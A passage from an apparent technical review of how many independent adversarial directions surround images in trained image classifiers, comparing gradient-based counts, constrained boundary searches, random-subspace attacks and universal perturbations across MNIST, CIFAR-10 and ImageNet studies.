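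For each network, the researchers took 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 orthogonal directions per image. They used max-norm budgets of 4, 10 and 16 on a pixel scale of 256 steps. The cap of 100 is low for an input with more than 100,000 values, so a count near 100 may mean that the search stopped too early.

The table lists these results alongside error rates at a budget of 16 from the same paper. These error rates include the 22% to 24% of images that the networks misclassify without any attack.

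| Version of Inception v3 | Orthogonal directions per image | Error under a single-step attack on the network itself | Highest error under attacks transferred from other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than 50 for 30% of images | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Adversarially trained | None for about 80% of images; 90 or more for most of the rest (budgets of 10 and 16) | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble-trained | Many for only a small fraction of images | 30.0% | 34.0% |

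The distribution for the adversarially trained network has two peaks. Most images have zero directions, but most of the others have 90 or more. Perturbations computed on other networks fooled the model more often than perturbations computed from its own gradient, so the zeros do not mean that training removed the errors around most images.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* offers gradient masking as the explanation, in which training makes the gradient misleading without removing nearby errors. The only perturbations used in training follow the network's own gradient. The network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust to them or by curving the loss surface sharply around each image, so that the gradient no longer points toward the errors.

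Several measurements support this explanation. On the ordinary network, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a stronger iterative attack achieved, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not simply become small.

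Many of the images with a count of zero must have errors within reach that GAAS missed because it relies on the gradient at the image itself. The most direct evidence is an attack that takes a small random step away from the sharply curved area around the image before it computes the gradient. At the same total budget, this raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

Masking accounts for the counts of zero but not for the peak at 90 or more, which the paper does not explain. The increase in gradient length may contribute to the peak where the gradient is still informative, because a longer gradient gives a higher count in the linear formula.

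The results for the ensemble-trained network are harder to interpret. It resisted transferred attacks better than the ordinary network, with a highest error of 34.0% compared with 51.2%. Its gradient was also more informative than the adversarially trained network's, with the single-step attack achieving 13% of the stronger attack's loss.

Even so, the attack with a random first step fooled it about as often as it fooled the adversarially trained network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* presents the low direction count as showing that the space of adversarial examples has fewer dimensions. A safer reading is that fewer errors lie in directions aligned with the gradient at the image. Many images still have errors within the perturbation budget, and GAAS does not measure how many directions those errors cover.

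All the ImageNet direction counts are for single models. The researchers measured how often ordinary attacks transfer between these networks, but they did not test the orthogonal directions from one network on another, so there is no ImageNet figure comparable to the 24.87 shared directions on MNIST.

### Later use of the method and the figure

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2017 transfer count on modern networks. The closest reuse of GAAS is in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), which applied the max-norm version to two ensembles, each of five small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One ensemble was trained normally, and the other was trained with a penalty that discouraged its members from having aligned gradients.

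The chance of finding a given number of orthogonal directions was lower for the diverse ensemble at all three budgets (0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). Kariyappa and Qureshi plotted these chances but did not report an average count or test the directions on a separate model. They list set sizes of 4, 25, 36 and 64. The 25 is probably a mistake for 16, since no Hadamard matrix of order 25 exists.

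An ensemble can have a lower count than a single model even if each of its members has as many adversarial directions as that model. Suppose five linear models have gradients of equal length and the same margin between the right and wrong labels. If all the gradients point the same way, their average has the same length as each of them. If they are orthogonal, the average is shorter by a factor of √5. The ensemble's boundary is then √5 times as far away, and its direction count under the ℓ2 norm is a fifth as large. The members are harder to fool together, although each is as vulnerable on its own as when the gradients align.

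*PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against attacks transferred from public models, includes a related check on CIFAR-10. The researchers grouped 264 adversarial versions of a single image by the type of source model used to make them. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plots for three images gave some evidence that perturbations from adversarially trained sources lie in a low-dimensional space.

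This analysis describes the perturbations that a collection of attacks produced, which is different from counting the orthogonal directions that would have worked. If every attack followed nearly the same gradient, the analysis would give very few dimensions even for an image where 100 orthogonal directions would have worked.

The abstract by Tramèr and colleagues presents the count of 25 as a general property of adversarial examples, and only the body of the paper ties it to two MNIST networks. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, repeat it without the dataset, models or perturbation budget when they argue that testing a system against every possible transferred attack is infeasible. That conclusion may well be right, but a count from two small digit classifiers adds little support for it.

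The 2017 experiment showed that two separately trained networks can share many orthogonal adversarial directions around the same image. The number depends on the pair of networks, dropping to 2.24 for convolutional networks, and probably depends just as much on the perturbation budget. If the fully connected source behaved linearly, halving the budget from 5 to 2.5 would reduce its 44 directions to about 11, and no more than that could transfer.

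## Counts from constrained search for the nearest boundary

GAAS constructs all its directions from the gradient at the image. Paiton and colleagues instead searched repeatedly for the decision boundary itself, each time excluding the directions already used, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they searched for up to 50 orthogonal perturbations per image and found all 50 for every image they tested.

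### The search

The first search looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network. The second looks for the shortest one at right angles to the first, the third for the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. Search number n minimises

1/J(x + rₙ, y) + c‖rₙ‖₂,

where J is the loss and c is a weight that a binary search adjusts. The first term favours a high loss and the second a short perturbation. The solution must also meet three conditions:

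- some wrong label scores higher than the right one;
- every pixel value of x + rₙ stays between 0 and 1;
- rₙ · rᵢ = 0 for every earlier perturbation rᵢ.

The attack needs the condition on the labels because it doesn't target a particular wrong label. Without the condition, the optimiser could converge to an image for which all labels score the same.

Paiton and colleagues solved each problem with Ipopt, a general-purpose program for constrained optimisation. No solver can guarantee the shortest perturbation for a deep network, so each length is an upper limit on the true distance. Taking the shortest perturbation first can also yield fewer perturbations within the budget than choosing them all together. In the flat-wall sketch with a budget of 1.5 metres, the first arrow would point straight at the wall, leaving only parallel arrows that never reach it, so the search would count 1 where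 k is 2. The number of perturbations it finds within a budget is therefore a lower limit on the direction count.

### Why 50 means something different here

For a two-class linear model, the GAAS count grows with the budget, but the successive search finds only one direction no matter how large the budget is.

With ten labels, a linear model has up to nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each wrong label. Any part of a perturbation that is perpendicular to the normals of all these boundaries adds length without changing any relevant score difference, so a shortest perturbation never contains such a part. All the successive perturbations therefore lie in the space spanned by the normals, which has at most nine orthogonal directions.

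A count of 50 is well above this. With only nine wrong labels, at least one must account for six or more of the 50 directions, but a flat boundary could account for only one. The boundary with that label must therefore curve or have several faces.

Pixel limits or an inexact solver could produce extra directions even in a linear model. A pixel already at its limit cannot move further, so the shortest permitted perturbation is no longer perpendicular to the boundary, and later searches can still use part of the perpendicular direction. An inexact solver would have the same effect. Pixel limits should matter little on CIFAR-10, where a perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual 256-step scale.

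Tramèr and colleagues tried two successive searches that used only the network's behaviour close to the image, and these found fewer than three directions on average. Ipopt could use the network's actual scores as far out as the boundary.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The study compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. One copy of each had ordinary training and another had adversarial training with perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5. The study used 100 test images, ten per label, all of which the networks classified correctly.

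Paiton and colleagues report accuracy along each successive direction. The ordinary network has 95.25% accuracy on clean images. At perturbation size 0.25, its accuracy is 1.91% along the first direction and 10.48% along the tenth, and at size 0.5 it is zero along all ten. The adversarially trained network has 90.83% accuracy on clean images. At size 0.25, its accuracy is 79.93% along the first direction and equal to its clean-image accuracy from the fourth onwards. At size 0.5, it is 65.4% along the first and 87.2% along the tenth.

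These figures equal the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that remain correctly classified, so they convert into counts of images fooled:

| ℓ2 size | Training | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Ordinary | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
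| 0.5 | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | Adversarial | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Adversarial | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

At size 0.5, every image has at least ten orthogonal directions on the ordinary network, but only four images do on the adversarially trained one. However, the adversarially trained network at size 2 has similar counts to the ordinary network at size 0.25. Adversarial training seems mainly to have pushed the boundary outwards by a factor of about eight, without much reducing the number of directions in which it is relatively close.

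The table can also be compared with the flat-boundary formula, (ε/m)². On the ordinary network, the first direction fails to fool 54 images at size 0.1, so their minimum fooling distance m is apparently above 0.1. The tenth direction fools 89 images at size 0.25. At least 43 images must be in both groups. For those 43, a single flat boundary would allow at most six orthogonal directions within 0.25, but the search found ten. For a flat boundary to allow ten, the true m would have to be below 0.08, so the solver would have had to overestimate it by more than a quarter on each of those images. That is possible but unlikely, since Paiton and colleagues found that their first distances agreed with earlier estimates.

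For the adversarially trained network, the same comparison gives at least 21 images that have both m above 1 and ten directions within 2. A single flat boundary would allow only three such directions. Neither comparison rules out several flat boundaries at similar distances.

Some of the longer perturbations may change the image so much that the network's new label is not an error. The changes become noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. A ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse. The adversarially trained network's perturbations often had recognisable content, such as wheel-like shapes on boats that it then labelled as cars.

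Architecture affected boundary distance much less than training did. The two ordinary networks had similar distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, WideResNet-70-16 had the more distant boundary, as expected from its better accuracy under attack.

### Between the axes

Even if 50 directions each succeed, mixtures of them may fail. Paiton and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random mixtures from each subspace and using a binary search to find the boundary along each one. They drew the weights for each mixture from a normal distribution, so a mixture could include the reverse of a successful perturbation.

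The average distance rose smoothly but less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, growing fastest over the first few. This is weaker evidence than the lengths of the axes, because a flat boundary would also produce less-than-proportional growth. Random directions in a k-dimensional subspace containing the boundary's perpendicular would meet it at a typical distance that grows only as √k.

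The averages also leave out many directions. Paiton and colleagues reported a distance only when the boundary point lay within the permitted pixel range, which was true for at least 40% of the sampled directions on the ordinary network and at least 60% on the adversarially trained one. The omitted boundary points are probably farther away in general, so the averages understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction.

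A single flat boundary lies ahead in only half of all directions, so it could never account for more than 50%. The 60% figure therefore implies that many images have a boundary within range on opposite sides, unlike in the linear case.

Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary recedes between the axes by dividing the largest sampled distance by the largest distance along an axis. The ratio was consistently lower after adversarial training. In cross-sections through individual images on the ordinary network, the boundary usually moves outwards gradually between two axes, but in a minority of cases it extends much farther, and the region of errors around those images has gaps.

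### MNIST and the limits on pixels

The search did worse on MNIST, where it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the 500 test images. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how close the images are to the limits of the pixel range.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and can only become brighter. If two perturbations brighten the same background pixels, those pixels add a positive amount to their dot product. The perturbations can be orthogonal only if they brighten different background pixels or if opposite changes to the digit's strokes cancel that amount. Each added direction makes it harder to find another orthogonal one. In six-dimensional subspaces on the ordinary network, 90% of sampled directions met the boundary only outside the permitted range.

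The lower count is therefore weak evidence about whether MNIST networks have simpler boundaries than CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST results for later directions are also hard to interpret. At size 4, the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 37.46% along the ninth direction to 32.74% along the tenth, although a tenth direction should be no easier to exploit than a ninth. This is probably because the average for the tenth direction leaves out images with only nine.

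Paiton and colleagues repeated the MNIST search on networks trained from five different random starting points. The number and length of the perturbations varied little, and less between networks than between images. They did not test the perturbations from one network on another, either here or on CIFAR-10, so they did not measure how many directions the networks share. Similar lengths do not imply similar directions, because two networks could each have a boundary at distance 2 in ten orthogonal directions and have none of those directions in common.

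### The objection to clipped directions

Keeping pixels in range during the search also avoids a fault that Paiton and colleagues identify in GAAS. Tramèr and colleagues constructed orthogonal perturbations and then clipped the resulting images, which left no exactly orthogonal pair in the check on 100 MNIST images. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the subspaces used for the 2017 dimension counts are ill-defined, and they make the same criticism of a 2018 study by He, Li and Song that measured boundary distances along 784 random directions.

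The objection is correct, but vectors that are not exactly orthogonal can still point in many different directions. A simple model gives an idea of how much they overlap after clipping. Suppose every pixel is black and the perturbations have random entries centred on zero. Clipping sets all the negative entries to zero. The cosine between two perturbations then averages 1/π, or 0.32, which puts them about 71° apart instead of 90°.

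In this model, the clipped perturbations overlap because they all share one component, a general brightening of the image. This component accounts for about a third of each perturbation's squared length, and the remaining parts are still nearly orthogonal to one another. 44 clipped perturbations (the average number GAAS found on the fully connected source) would therefore still span 44 dimensions. Clipping would also reduce each perturbation's length from 5 to about 3.5, so the perturbations that reached the network were probably weaker than the stated budget implies.

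Spanning 44 dimensions is too weak a test by itself, though. On MNIST, any perturbation that fools the network by some margin is surrounded by a small ball of others that also fool it, and that ball contains 784 linearly independent vectors that could all lie within one degree of each other. A useful measure has to discount vectors that nearly coincide, as effective rank does. Common formulas for effective rank would give the simple model a value between about 8 and 41, depending on how heavily they penalise the shared brightening, so the formula would have to be reported with the number.

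Nobody appears to have published the effective rank of the clipped GAAS perturbations. A second check would be to apply only the component they share, which brightens the background. If that alone fools the network, the 44 perturbations succeed largely for the same reason. If it doesn't, the original count is roughly right, although the clipped perturbations are not orthogonal. The objection does not apply to the DREBIN count, where each perturbation changed a separate group of features, and it should matter less for colour photographs, which usually have fewer pixels at their minimum or maximum value.

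### Curvature at the nearest boundary

The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) uses it for this reason to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. How soon a second, orthogonal perturbation meets the boundary depends on how the surface bends from there. Suppose it bends around the image like the inside of a sphere of radius R. A perturbation at right angles to the shortest one then reaches the boundary at distance

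√(2Rm − m²).

If R is 3.6 times m, this distance is about 2.5m. As the surface flattens, R grows without limit and so does the distance.

A surface in d-dimensional space has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of orthogonal directions along the surface. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured these curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small convolutional networks. Most were close to zero, and only a few were substantial. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* reports that the loss of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training also curves strongly in certain adversarial directions, while networks behave almost linearly in most random directions.

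Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on ResNet-50 for 50 images, with ten adversarial directions for each. They used smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, where positive means the boundary bends around the image. Curvature was larger within the subspaces they had found than within random ones, and larger at boundaries close to an image than at boundaries between two test images.

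On the ordinary network, the average curvature was negative, so the boundary mostly bends away from the image. Fawzi and colleagues also describe a bias towards negative curvature, but their text gives a negative average near unaltered images, while their results table lists a positive average for 97% of points on one network and 94% on the other. This discrepancy weakens the agreement between the two findings.

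A boundary that bends away from the image should have fewer orthogonal directions than a flat one, yet at least 43 images had more. Curvature describes the boundary only near one point, so the successive searches probably reach different faces of it, each of which bends away from the image locally. These faces may still belong to the same connected region. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet inputs to which a network gave the same label, including pairs of a normal image and an adversarial one, and looked for a continuous path between them that kept the label throughout. They found one for all 1,000 pairs of each type. The regions were connected but irregular in shape. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually did not.

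Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formulas in earlier curvature studies. They tested two of them on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/R, and both gave errors. The first, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, returns d values instead of d − 1. The reported error is exactly what one extra zero would produce, and the other values appear to be right. The second, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, was off by as much as 150 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1. It differs from the first only in that it doesn't scale the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same unscaled expression. Their curvature values are unreliable if their code used it as printed, but unaffected if the scaling is missing only from the text.

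A different method supports the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) estimated curvature from predicted labels alone by fitting circular arcs to the boundary in two-dimensional slices. For CIFAR-10 boundary points at a distance of 1 to 2, the average log curvature was −0.63 for a normally trained network and between −1.64 and −3.32 for seven robust networks. On ImageNet, in the nearest distance band, it was 3.24 for a normally trained ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained ones.

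These are rough estimates. In the CIFAR-10 slices, the estimated perpendicular to the boundary was typically off by about 40°. Sun also aimed each attack at a chosen label, and found that the boundary with a chosen label curves more than the boundary with the nearest wrong label. Sun and Paiton and colleagues agree on the effect of training, but they describe different parts of the decision boundary, because Sun's distances are several times those at which Paiton and colleagues found the ordinary network's boundary.

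Flatter boundaries did not limit the adversarially trained network to a few adversarial directions, perhaps because more wrong labels lay close to each image. Paiton and colleagues found that the wrong labels around an image were more varied after adversarial training for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50. The effect was weaker in WideResNet-70-16, where it held for six classes. Such an image is like the point in the cubical room, which has flat walls on several sides at similar distances.

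## Attacks confined to randomly chosen subspaces

Random-subspace experiments confine the attacker to a subspace chosen without using the model, whereas GAAS and the nearest-boundary search use the model to choose their directions. The researcher either looks for the smallest successful perturbation in the subspace, or limits the perturbation's size and records how often the attack succeeds. Each image usually gets its own subspace, so the results describe typical subspaces rather than a single unusual one.

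### The cost of losing dimensions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a simple rule for the ℓ2 norm. If a random subspace has s of the input's d dimensions, the smallest fooling perturbation inside it is about √(d/s) times as long as the minimum fooling distance m. (They write the rule as √(d/m), with m for the size of the subspace.)

The rule is easy to derive for a linear model with two classes. Let c be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace when the gradient itself has length 1. The attacker does best by moving the image along this projection, and each unit of movement brings it c units closer to the boundary. If the image starts at distance m from the boundary, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length m/c.

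We still need to find c. Projecting a fixed arrow onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random arrow onto a fixed subspace, so we can let the arrow be random and take the first s axes as the subspace. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The squares of the s coordinates inside the subspace therefore add up to s/d on average, so c is about √(s/d), and m/c is about m√(d/s).

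For an ImageNet model with 150,528 inputs, 1% of the dimensions is 1,505, and the rule gives a perturbation ten times as long as m. With 1,000 labels, the theorem for linear classifiers puts the multiple between 9.2 and 11.0 with about 98% probability. If m is 1, the perturbation has length 10 and, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by less than 7 steps on the 256-step scale. A perturbation along a single random direction would typically need a length of about 388, enough to move every pixel value from one end of its range to the other.

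Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured multiple by the predicted one, so a perfect match would give 1:

| Network | 1/4 of dimensions | 1/16 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

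The match is very close. The 4% excess on ImageNet is probably real, since chance variation in c would add less than 0.1% in a subspace of 1,505 dimensions. The boundary may curve slightly away from the image, or the search may work less well in small subspaces.

For curved boundaries, the proof limits how sharply the boundary can bend. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the image's distance from the boundary must fit against the boundary at every point, on both sides, without crossing it. Real networks may well violate this condition, because the curvature studies found a few directions in which the boundary bends strongly. The proof's conclusion could still hold for them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and those directions lie mostly outside a small random subspace.

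### How the norm changes the cost

*How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* measures success rates instead of distances. Godfrey and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. Each attack took 16 steps and could change only a random subset of the pixel values. On MNIST, they also tried subspaces at random angles to the pixel axes and got similar results for the ℓ2 norm.

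For each norm, the success curves for different subspace sizes became nearly identical once the researchers rescaled the budget. Success depended on the single quantity

ε (s/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p identifies the norm. For the ℓ2 norm, p and q are both 2, so the budget has to grow as √(d/s), in agreement with the rule above. For the max norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the budget has to grow as d/s.

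| Share of pixel values the attacker can change | Budget needed, ℓ2 norm | Budget needed, max norm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |

The linear model explains the difference. Under the max norm, each pixel has its own limit, and the attacker raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A random 1% of the pixels contributes about 1% of that sum. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the perturbation's total length, so an attacker who loses access to some pixels can change the others more, which makes up for part of the lost effect.

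Suppose an attack fools an ImageNet model by changing every pixel value by one step out of 256. An attacker who could change only 1% of the values would have to change each by about 100 steps, producing conspicuous specks.

The max-norm rule applies only to subsets of pixels. In a subspace at a random angle to the pixel axes, a perturbation changes nearly every pixel, and the size of the smallest perturbation that fools a linear model would again grow roughly as √(d/s). The formula works less well for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, because an ℓ1 attacker does best by changing only the most influential pixel available, and that pixel's influence falls only slowly as the subset shrinks.

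Godfrey and colleagues report that success falls sharply only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. This figure depends on the budgets they tried. If success depends only on ε(s/d)^(1/q), an attacker with a larger budget can control a smaller share of the dimensions before success drops. For a linear model under the max norm, an attacker with ten times the minimum budget needs about 10% of the pixels, while one with twice the minimum needs half of them.

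Their success rate also counts images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The ResNet50's clean accuracy was about 73%, so its curves start at about 27% error.

Restricting an attack to a subspace is different from changing the size of the input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares image resolutions from 64 to 400 and finds that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. On one dataset of seed images, the average squared change per pixel fell by a factor of about 15, but the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose by a factor of about 1.6. The √(d/s) rule does not predict this result, because it compares different subspaces of the same input space for one fixed model.

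### What makes a subspace usable

Moving an image within a subspace at right angles to a linear model's gradient brings it no closer to the decision boundary, so attacks confined to that subspace fail. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) generalized this observation into a condition. They call a subspace adversarially viable, with parameters α and δ, if the projection of the unit gradient onto it has length at least α for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs. For a random subspace, the share is also an average over the choice of subspace.

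A random s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space meets the condition with α slightly below √(s/d). On ImageNet, a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions captures at least 0.09 of the gradient's length with about 99.9% probability. Subspaces computed from many images' gradients can be viable with far fewer dimensions.

A puzzle about attackers who can only query a model motivated this research on random subspaces. SimBA, an attack from 2019, changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an ImageNet image, about 1.1% of the total, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. It succeeds partly because even a small random set of coordinates usually contains a usable part of the gradient.

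Dohmatob and colleagues then prove lower bounds on the fooling rate, the share of inputs in one class that the attacker can push into the other. The bounds have the form

fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ ᾱε) − δ − γ,

where P is a share of the inputs. The margin is the model's score divided by the length of its gradient, which for a linear model is the distance to the boundary. The quantity ᾱ is α after a deduction for curvature, and γ is the share of inputs at which the gradient is too weak. A high guaranteed rate therefore requires a subspace aligned with the gradient, margins that are small compared with the budget, and a gradient that is strong at most inputs and changes little over the length of the perturbation.

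The last requirement is hard to meet in small subspaces. In one version of the theorem, the gradient has a length of at least β and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The budget ε can then be at most αβ/L, and the bound counts only inputs with a margin below αε/2. The guarantee therefore covers only margins below α²β/(2L), or about (s/d)β/(2L) for a random subspace. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the largest margin covered is a hundredth of that for the full space. The curvature limit in *Robustness of classifiers* also shrinks in proportion to s/d.

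The theorems cover only two-class models. For neural networks, the researchers proved that the conditions hold when the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, or when a two-layer network's weights stay close to their starting values during training, but not for fully trained networks in general.

They also attacked a fully trained LeNet that separated the MNIST digits 0 and 8. Perturbations from random subspaces fooled it at rates above the predicted lower bounds. For this comparison, they set the change in the gradient to zero, so the experiment supports the linear approximation but doesn't test whether the theorem's smoothness conditions hold.

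### How far a random perturbation is from a successful one

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, start from random perturbations instead of random subspaces. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is meant to distinguish a model with few successful perturbations from one with many, even when an attacker can always find at least one. For the ℓ2 norm, they draw a random direction, find the smallest angle between it and a successful perturbation of length ε, and average this angle over 100 directions per image.

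On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, an undefended ResNet-18 had a sparsity of 0.180 radians (about 10°). Adversarially trained networks had sparsities between 0.515 and 0.590 radians (about 30° to 34°) on the images where the attack still succeeded. On ImageNet with ε = 1, an undefended ResNet-50 had a sparsity of 0.194 radians, and two adversarially trained networks had sparsities of 0.415 and 0.426 radians.

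A single flat boundary would also put a fooling perturbation close to nearly every direction. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and fooling perturbations lie within arccos(m/ε) of the gradient, so the attacker must turn by about arcsin(m/ε). An angle of 0.180 then corresponds to m ≈ 0.09. This is close to the distances that Paiton and colleagues found on an ordinary ResNet-50, where perturbations of length 0.1 fooled the model on 46 of 100 images.

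The angle also varied little across starting directions. Its standard deviation was below 0.022, compared with the about 0.018 that a flat boundary would give. For the undefended network, ℓ2 sparsity may therefore contain little information beyond the minimum fooling distance.

Under the max norm, Olivier and Raj begin with random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget of 8/255. They count how many randomly chosen values the attacker must be free to reset. The attacker needed an average of 57 of the 3,072 values against the undefended network, compared with 202 to 277 against the adversarially trained ones.

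These counts do not directly give the share of perturbations that succeed. Olivier and Raj relate the two by assuming that successful perturbations are scattered evenly, and they point out that the relation fails if the perturbations are concentrated on one side. For example, suppose a model errs whenever one pixel value goes up. Half of all noise patterns would fool it, but the attacker would need to control an average of 768 values, because the one that matters could be anywhere in the random order. That average would make the model look more robust than any of the trained networks.

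Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions whole class regions span. They started from random noise images and changed each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then calculated the participation ratio of these images, which is an effective number of directions in which a set of points varies. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528.

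Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer effective dimensions. However, the starting noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so changing it only slightly would leave the ratio almost as high. The result is good evidence that a confident class region lies near most noise images, but it doesn't measure how many orthogonal perturbations fool a model around a real photograph.

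### A random subspace compared with one built from the gradient

On MNIST, the smallest fooling perturbation in a random 25-dimensional subspace is about √(784/25) = 5.6 times as long as m. The span of 25 GAAS directions contains the gradient, which is the best direction, so an attacker confined to that span needs a perturbation of length only m.

The number of orthogonal fooling directions differs just as much between the two subspaces. At a budget of 5m, a linear model has 25 such directions in the GAAS span. With the same budget in the random subspace, an attacker finds even one fooling perturbation less than one time in five. To find 25 orthogonal ones there, the attacker would typically need a budget of about 28m, at which the linear formula gives 784 directions for the full space.

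Success in random subspaces shows that vulnerability is spread thinly over nearly all directions, so an attacker can make up for missing dimensions with a larger perturbation budget. A linear model with a single fooling direction at budget m has this property too, so the success doesn't confirm the count of 25 from GAAS.

These experiments also didn't measure transfer, because no perturbation made for one model was tested on another. Suppose two linear models have gradients at right angles, and an image lies at distance m from both boundaries. In a random subspace with a few hundred dimensions or more, an attacker can fool either model with a perturbation of size about m√(d/s). But random projection roughly preserves angles, so the smallest perturbations for the two models are also nearly at right angles, and neither fools the other model.

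## Directions shared across images and tested on other models

GAAS and the nearest-boundary search both count directions around one image. Other researchers pool perturbations from thousands of images and look for directions that many of the perturbations share. If two networks' errors depend on the same few directions, an attacker could learn those directions on one network and use them against the other.

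### One perturbation for many images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's label on most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v still has the same label as x, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that would change the label and adds it to v. If v then exceeds a size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to that limit. The algorithm stops once v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

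The universal perturbations for ImageNet had either an ℓ2 length of at most 2,000 or a max norm of at most 10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 limit is about 4% of the average image's length of about 50,000. Under the max-norm limit, the perturbations changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. These fooling rates include label changes on images that the network had already misclassified.

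The algorithm used 10,000 training images for those results, but it also works with far fewer. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a fooling rate of roughly 60% using a different algorithm and 64 images.

A network can have several universal perturbations, and the algorithm finds a different one when it processes the images in a different order. Five perturbations found this way for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1, so each pair was at least 84° apart. If two of them each fool 79% of images, which is GoogLeNet's reported rate, then at least 58% of images are fooled by both. Those images would have at least two nearly orthogonal fooling directions, even though the algorithm didn't tailor either one to them.

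Retraining removed only some of these directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on images altered by ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round with fresh perturbations, it was 80.0%.

### Singular values of the boundary normals

To explain why universal perturbations exist, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how the orientation of the decision boundary varies between images. The shortest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class is perpendicular to the boundary. They computed this perturbation for many images, scaled each to length 1, and stacked them as the columns of a matrix N.

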